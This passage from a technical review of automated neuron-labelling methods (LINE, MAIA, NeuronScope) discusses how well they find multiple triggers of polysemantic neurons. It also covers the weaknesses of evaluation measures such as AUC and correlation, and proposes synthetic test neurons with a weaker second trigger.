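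A further step would be to search from each starting class separately. For neuron 1255, one set of rounds could have explored weights and another pool tables, with Llama given only the concepts from the current set. The prompt would need at least one worked example in which two high-scoring concepts are unrelated. With the same total of ten rounds, each search would be shorter, but the best scores rise fastest in the first five or six rounds.

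The score itself could reward a concept for being new. If F is the set of concepts already found, one possibility is:

s′(t) = s(t) − max over u in F of sim(t, u) · s(u)

Here sim(t, u) is the CLIP similarity of the two concepts' names, from 0 to 1. Suppose the search has already found "boat" with a score of 4. "Ship" also activates the neuron at 4, but its similarity to "boat" is 0.9, so its new score is 4 − 3.6 = 0.4. "Lamp" activates the neuron at 3 and has a similarity of 0.1, so its new score is 3 − 0.4 = 2.6, and the search now ranks it above "ship". This penalty carries the same risk as the diversity term in *Feature Visualization*, which can reward differences that have nothing to do with the neuron. A minimum activation, such as the level that only 1 percent of real images exceed, would exclude unrelated concepts that barely activate the neuron.

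None of these changes would help find a trigger that neither the class list nor Llama suggests. LINE uses real images only in the initial sweep. In later rounds, it could collect the photographs that activate the neuron strongly but don't fit any concept found so far, and have a captioning model describe them for Llama's next prompt. This would combine the loop with the removal of explained images and give Llama evidence about what else activates the neuron.

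Finally, LINE could return every concept that individually passes a test, instead of only the best one. Zaigrajew and colleagues applied a suitable test to the main labels of some neurons, using an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from a photograph. When the model removed a volcano or a steam train, the activation of the corresponding neuron fell almost to zero. The edits sometimes failed or changed other parts of the picture, so a person still had to inspect them. For neuron 153, the same procedure could remove the lamp from photographs that contain a lamp but no street sign. If the activation fell, lamps should get their own label.

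## Tests on neurons whose triggers are known

If a method finds two triggers for a real hidden neuron, a researcher can check both with pictures of each. But the researcher can't tell whether the method missed a third, because there is no complete list of the neuron's triggers. Output neurons each have only one intended concept, so they can't test whether a method finds several. To count missed triggers, researchers need artificial neurons whose triggers they chose themselves.

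### An agent that runs experiments

Researchers at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) built neurons with known triggers to test MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, which they introduced in 2024. MAIA uses GPT-4V to write short programs that run experiments on a neuron. After each experiment, GPT-4V uses the results to revise its hypotheses and write the next program. In MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, Tamar Rott Shaham, one of MAIA's developers, contrasts this process with methods that label a neuron in a single step.

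The programs can call a tool that returns the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most, with the active regions highlighted. Other tools generate new pictures with Stable Diffusion or edit existing ones. For example, MAIA can test whether a neuron responds to a bow tie or to its wearer by replacing the tie with a plain shirt. For each picture, MAIA receives the neuron's highest activation at any position, so the rest of the image doesn't dilute the response to a small trigger. To help limit confirmation bias, MAIA can also get descriptions of the pictures from a copy of GPT-4V that has no record of the earlier experiments.

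MAIA's instructions allow for polysemantic neurons much more clearly than LINE's do. They give "dogs OR cars OR birds" as a possible hypothesis and ask for every concept in the final description. But they also tell GPT-4V to update its hypotheses only if new images activate the neuron more than earlier ones did. If boats give an activation of 4 and lamps 3, a picture of a lamp can't meet this condition once MAIA has tested a boat. MAIA may still identify lamps as a trigger if lamps appear among the first 15 photographs, or if GPT-4V doesn't follow the rule strictly.

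The researchers also report that MAIA sometimes stops too early. When a generated picture activates the neuron more than any of the photographs, MAIA may write a label that fits only that picture. In one case, it based an overly specific description on a single underwater scene. LINE similarly gets stuck on its highest-scoring path, although MAIA has far more freedom to choose its next experiment.

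MAIA seems to do better when it has a short list of alternatives to check. In another experiment, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of four dog breeds, each of which usually appeared against one type of background. They asked MAIA to find neurons that responded to a single breed on any background, and to reject any neuron that also responded to another breed, "even at lower magnitudes of activation".

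MAIA kept 22 of 50 neurons. A classifier that used only these neurons was 83.7 percent accurate on pictures with different backgrounds. Accuracy was 75.7 percent with 22 neurons that a standard statistical method chose from the same data, and 70.5 percent with random sets of 22. The result suggests that MAIA can often detect unwanted secondary responses, though the researchers didn't check its decision on each neuron. Unlike in this test, a researcher labelling an ordinary hidden neuron has no list of possible triggers.

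### Building neurons with chosen triggers

MAIA's synthetic neurons use an object detector to imitate a real neuron. The approach follows FIND, an earlier benchmark from MIT CSAIL that tests interpretability methods on functions with known behaviour. A researcher chooses a concept, such as "boat", and the detector, Grounded DINO, is run on each image to detect it. The detector's confidence that the concept is present serves as the neuron's activation. A second model, SAM, outlines the object, so MAIA receives a highlighted region as it would from a real neuron.

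The researchers built monosemantic neurons, polysemantic neurons with two alternative triggers, and conditional neurons, which respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog only when there is a leash. The published list contains 45 monosemantic, 24 polysemantic and 19 conditional neurons, a total of 88, but the researchers report 85. The concepts come from a collection of human-written descriptions of real neurons.

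For a polysemantic neuron with concepts A and B, the activation is:

a(x) = d_A(x) if only A is present

a(x) = d_B(x) if only B is present

a(x) = (d_A(x) + d_B(x)) / 2 if both are present

Here d is the detector's confidence. The researchers then searched CC3M, a large collection of captioned web images, for the 15 images that activated each synthetic neuron most, and gave these to MAIA as its starting images.

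To score the labels, the researchers showed people the true concept and two labels and asked which label matched it better. People preferred MAIA's label to the one from MILAN, the single-pass baseline, in 73 percent of comparisons, and to a human expert's label in 53 percent. They preferred the experts' labels to MILAN's in 83 percent. The experts were interpretability researchers who used the same tools as MAIA, but they labelled only a quarter of the neurons.

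These figures combine all three types of neuron, so they don't show how often MAIA found both triggers of a polysemantic one. They also only compare labels with each other. If a neuron responded to dogs and musical instruments, the label "dogs" could easily beat a vague one such as "animals and objects", even though it omits instruments. Scoring each trigger separately would have revealed such omissions.

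The synthetic neurons are also easier to label than many real ones because both triggers produce activations on the same confidence scale, and the researchers didn't deliberately make one weaker. The detector may be more confident about some concepts than others, but the test doesn't control this difference. Some of the 24 pairs, such as trucks and trains, dogs and horses, and red and purple, aren't clearly unrelated, though others, such as shoes and boats, are more clearly so.

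Averaging the two responses could mislead an agent that edits pictures. Suppose the detector's confidence is 0.9 for a boat and 0.5 for a lamp. Adding the lamp to a picture of the boat lowers the activation from 0.9 to 0.7, so the lamp appears to suppress the neuron. In a real neuron that adds up its inputs, a second trigger would normally raise the activation.

The researchers ran another test on both real and synthetic neurons. For each label from MAIA, MILAN and human experts, GPT-4 wrote seven descriptions of pictures that should activate the neuron and seven of neutral pictures. A second copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven descriptions that fitted each label best and the seven that fitted it least. For real neurons in ResNet-152, the best-fitting pictures had an average activation of 3.50 for MAIA's labels, 2.99 for MILAN's and 4.15 for the experts'. The neutral pictures averaged between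 1.33 and 1.42 for all three.

This test can detect a missed trigger only indirectly. If the expert found lamps and MAIA found only boats, some lamp pictures might end up in MAIA's neutral set and raise its average. But only seven of the 42 descriptions go into that set, and if none of the three labels included lamps, the test would probably have no lamp pictures.

Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3, a stronger image generator, improved MAIA's labels, so its tools had been at least partly limiting it. A later system, *AnyBottle* (2026), runs a MAIA-style agent on smaller vision-language models that researchers can host themselves. The agent can use real photographs and generate and edit images, and it must conclude after 25 rounds. The instruction in its system prompt is to describe a "specific visual concept", which seems less likely than MAIA's original instructions to encourage a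 list of unrelated triggers.

### Refining each description separately

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a method for language models, avoids making descriptions of different triggers compete. A language model first writes a broad explanation of the text passages that activate a neuron most. The explanation should include every plausible pattern, even if the result is untidy. The method then breaks the explanation into simple conditions and groups those with similar meanings. For one neuron, one group covered words about causes and another covered uses of prepositions.

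A refinement step then works on one group at a time. It starts with a description from the group, uses it to predict the neuron's activations on new text, and scores it by how well the predictions correlate with the real activations. A language model receives the earlier descriptions and their scores and proposes a better version. The scores mostly level off after about five rounds. In LINE, lamp and boat labels compete for places on the same scoreboard, whereas here a weaker trigger that has its own group is refined separately.

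Liu and colleagues tested four layers in each of three language models. Refinement raised the average score in all 12 cases, by about 0.05 to 0.10. In layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, the score rose from 0.517 to 0.619. The baseline was NeuronScope's own output before refinement, so the comparison measures the benefit of revising descriptions, not of separating them.

Refinement also can't add a trigger that the first explanation missed, because the number of groups is already fixed. NeuronScope found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in the other two models. Without known triggers, it is hard to tell whether Llama's neurons really have more concepts or the first explanations listed more.

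The scores don't apply to images, and Liu and colleagues leave other kinds of input to future work. A language model can read the exact words that activate a neuron, but a system for images would first have to identify the relevant object or texture. Testing a revised description might also require an image generator, which would add the errors that affected LINE and SIEVE. The separate refinement steps could be used for images, but with 2.2 to 5.5 concepts per neuron and five rounds for each concept, they would take about 11 to 28 rounds per neuron, compared with LINE's ten.

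### Checking the scores themselves

Better test neurons are of little use if the score doesn't fall when a label misses a trigger. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) checked 18 measures for this problem. They started with the correct concept for a neuron and a list of the inputs that contain it. In the missing-labels test, they removed a random half of the list, as if the concept were too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they doubled the list by adding random inputs, as if the concept were too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases.

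The missing-labels test closely matches the problem of polysemantic neurons. The researchers also make this connection, classing a label that captures only one of a neuron's concepts as too specific.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 for five images of boats and five of lamps, and 0 for the other 9,990 images in a dataset. The table compares a label for boats alone, a label for boats and lamps, and a label that covers boats, lamps and ten unrelated images. AUC counts ties as half a win, and MAD here is the plain difference between the two averages.

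| Measure | Boats | Boats and lamps | Boats, lamps and ten other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.9997 | 1 | 0.75 |
| MAD | 0.9995 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Simulation correlation | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

Omitting every lamp barely changes AUC, because there are only five lamps among 9,995 comparison images. If the neuron is active on a share p of all images, leaving out half of those images lowers AUC by about p/4. Oikarinen and colleagues require a fall of at least 0.001, so in this idealised case AUC passes only if the neuron is active on at least about 0.4 percent of images. Correlation and IoU fall sharply however rare the triggers are.

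The results on real networks follow the same pattern. The researchers tested eight settings, including vision and language models, and required a noticeable fall for more than 90 percent of neurons.

| Measure | Neurons with a lower score after removing labels | Neurons with a lower score after adding labels |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 52.8% | 99.99% |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
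| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Simulation correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of strongly activating images that fit the label. SIEVE's activation rate is a form of precision, and earlier sections called recall "coverage". Oikarinen and colleagues call the version of AUC in the table "inverse AUC". Their plain "AUC", which uses the label to predict which images activate the neuron, fails the extra-labels test.

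Only five measures passed both tests: correlation, IoU, cosine similarity, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall), and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation no longer passed when half the sampled images came from the top 0.2 percent of activations, because the sample then contained too few ordinary images to show that a label was too broad.

A high AUC or MAD is therefore very weak evidence that a label names every trigger. This limits what we can infer from LINE's high AUC and from the picture-based test of MAIA, which uses a score that Oikarinen and colleagues class as close to MAD.

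AUC and MAD are hard to avoid when testing with generated images. If a researcher generates pictures of boats and uses ordinary photographs as controls, some of the controls will also contain boats. These unmarked boats have little effect on AUC and MAD, but for the same reason, leaving lamps out of a label also has little effect. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated pictures and recall on real ones, then combining the two.

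They also tested whether each measure ranks correct labels above wrong ones on neurons with known functions, such as output neurons. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.76 for AUC and 0.70 for MAD. This supports using correlation to choose a neuron's main label, but each of these neurons has only one correct concept.

A measure can pass the sanity checks and still not give a higher score to a label that includes a weak second trigger. The missing-labels test removes inputs at random, so the missing half activates the neuron about as strongly as the rest. A real second trigger may be much weaker than the first, and a label that omits it can then have the higher correlation, as in the earlier boat-and-lamp dataset. Scoring each known trigger separately would avoid this.

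### Asking people about more than the top images

Human evaluations usually have the opposite weakness to AUC. If people judge only a neuron's top-activating images, they measure recall but can't tell whether a broad label also fits thousands of images that don't activate the neuron.

In their crowdsourced evaluation, Oikarinen and colleagues instead estimate the correlation over the whole dataset. Having three people check every image for one neuron and one label would cost about $600. To reduce the cost, the researchers select more of the images that are likely to affect the result:

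q(x) ∝ |a(x) · c(x)| + ε

Here q(x) is the probability of choosing image x, a(x) is the neuron's activation, and c(x) is SigLIP's estimate of whether the label fits the image. Both a(x) and c(x) are measured in standard deviations from their averages, and ε is a small number that gives every image some chance of selection. The researchers then correct for the uneven sampling by giving less weight to images they were more likely to choose. This method was about as accurate as random sampling but used a thirtieth of the images.

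Rater errors are a serious problem for rare concepts. In a trial on five neurons with clear concepts, such as lizards, people gave the wrong answer 13 percent of the time. At that rate, if 100 of 50,000 images showed lizards and one person checked each image, raters would correctly mark about 87 lizard images and wrongly mark almost 6,500 others as lizards.

To correct for this, the researchers combine the ratings with an estimate of how common the concept is. If 1 percent of images show lizards and two of three raters say that an image does, the probability that they are right is only about 6 percent, though a majority vote would count the image as showing a lizard. If all three agree, the probability rises to 75 percent. This method cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of five. Together, the two changes cut the cost of the full study from $108,000 to $720, or from about $600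 to $4 per label.

For polysemantic neurons, this is clearly better than judging the top images, because a trigger the label misses can lower the score even if it never appears in those images. But the raters only judge whether "boat" fits, so a low score doesn't show that the missing concept is "lamp".

Another of the sampling methods selects images by activation alone, without using SigLIP's estimate for the label. It was less accurate than the main method but much more accurate than random sampling. Because it doesn't favour images that fit the label, it would give raters more of the strongly activating images that the label fails to explain. Asking raters to describe those images could provide candidates for a second label.

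### A test for weaker triggers

A direct test of a multi-label method could build on MAIA's synthetic neurons and make one trigger deliberately weaker. For two unrelated concepts, such as boats and lamps, the activation could be:

a(x) = d₁(x) + s · d₂(x)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the detector's confidence in each concept, and s is the strength of the second trigger. Setting s to 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 would show how recovery changes as the trigger gets weaker. The probing dataset could contain as many images of the second concept as of the first, or one-tenth or one-fiftieth as many. With 20 pairs of concepts, these 12 combinations of strength and image ratio give 240 neurons. At LINE's usual speed of six to nine minutes per neuron, the test would take 24 to 36 hours, plus the time to run the detector.

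The test should also include neurons with only one trigger, especially one that varies in appearance, such as dogs seen from different sides. A method that always returns two labels would do well on polysemantic neurons, and these controls would show whether a method reports a second trigger that doesn't exist.

A researcher could test whether a label matches a trigger by running pictures of what the label describes through the two detectors separately. A label would match "lamp" if at least 80 percent of its pictures set off the lamp detector and at least half of the real lamp images fit the label. The first condition excludes labels that are too broad, such as "man-made object", and the second excludes labels that are too narrow, such as "red desk lamp". Both thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, so people should check the borderline cases.

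Synonyms would then match the same trigger and count only once. The next table shows how the test would score several answers for a neuron that responds strongly to boats and weakly to lamps.

| Labels returned | Found boats | Found lamps | False labels | Repeated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boat | yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| boat, vessel, watercraft | yes | no | 0 | 2 |
| boat, lamp, cushion | yes | yes | 1 | 0 |
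| boat, lamp | yes | yes | 0 | 0 |
| man-made object | no | no | 1 | 0 |

Recall for each trigger is the share of neurons for which at least one label matches it. The strong and weak triggers need separate figures, because a method that always finds the strong trigger and never the weak one would still average 50 percent recall. The false-label rate is the share of returned labels that match neither trigger. Every method should have the same maximum number of labels, because a long list could achieve high recall by chance.

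Methods that use a network's weights, such as PURE and DUNE, can't run on a neuron made from a detector. To test them, a researcher could add a unit to the last layer of an image classifier and set its weights to the "speedboat" weights plus half the "table lamp" weights, so that its activation would be the speedboat score plus half the table-lamp score. Lamps might lower the speedboat score enough to cancel what they add through the table-lamp score, so the researcher would first have to confirm that both objects activate the new unit.

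The most informative baseline for a search loop would be a list of the highest-scoring classes from LINE's initial sweep, with synonyms merged and as many labels as the full search returns. If the search recovered no more of the weak triggers than this list, its extra rounds would be improving the first label without helping to find the second.
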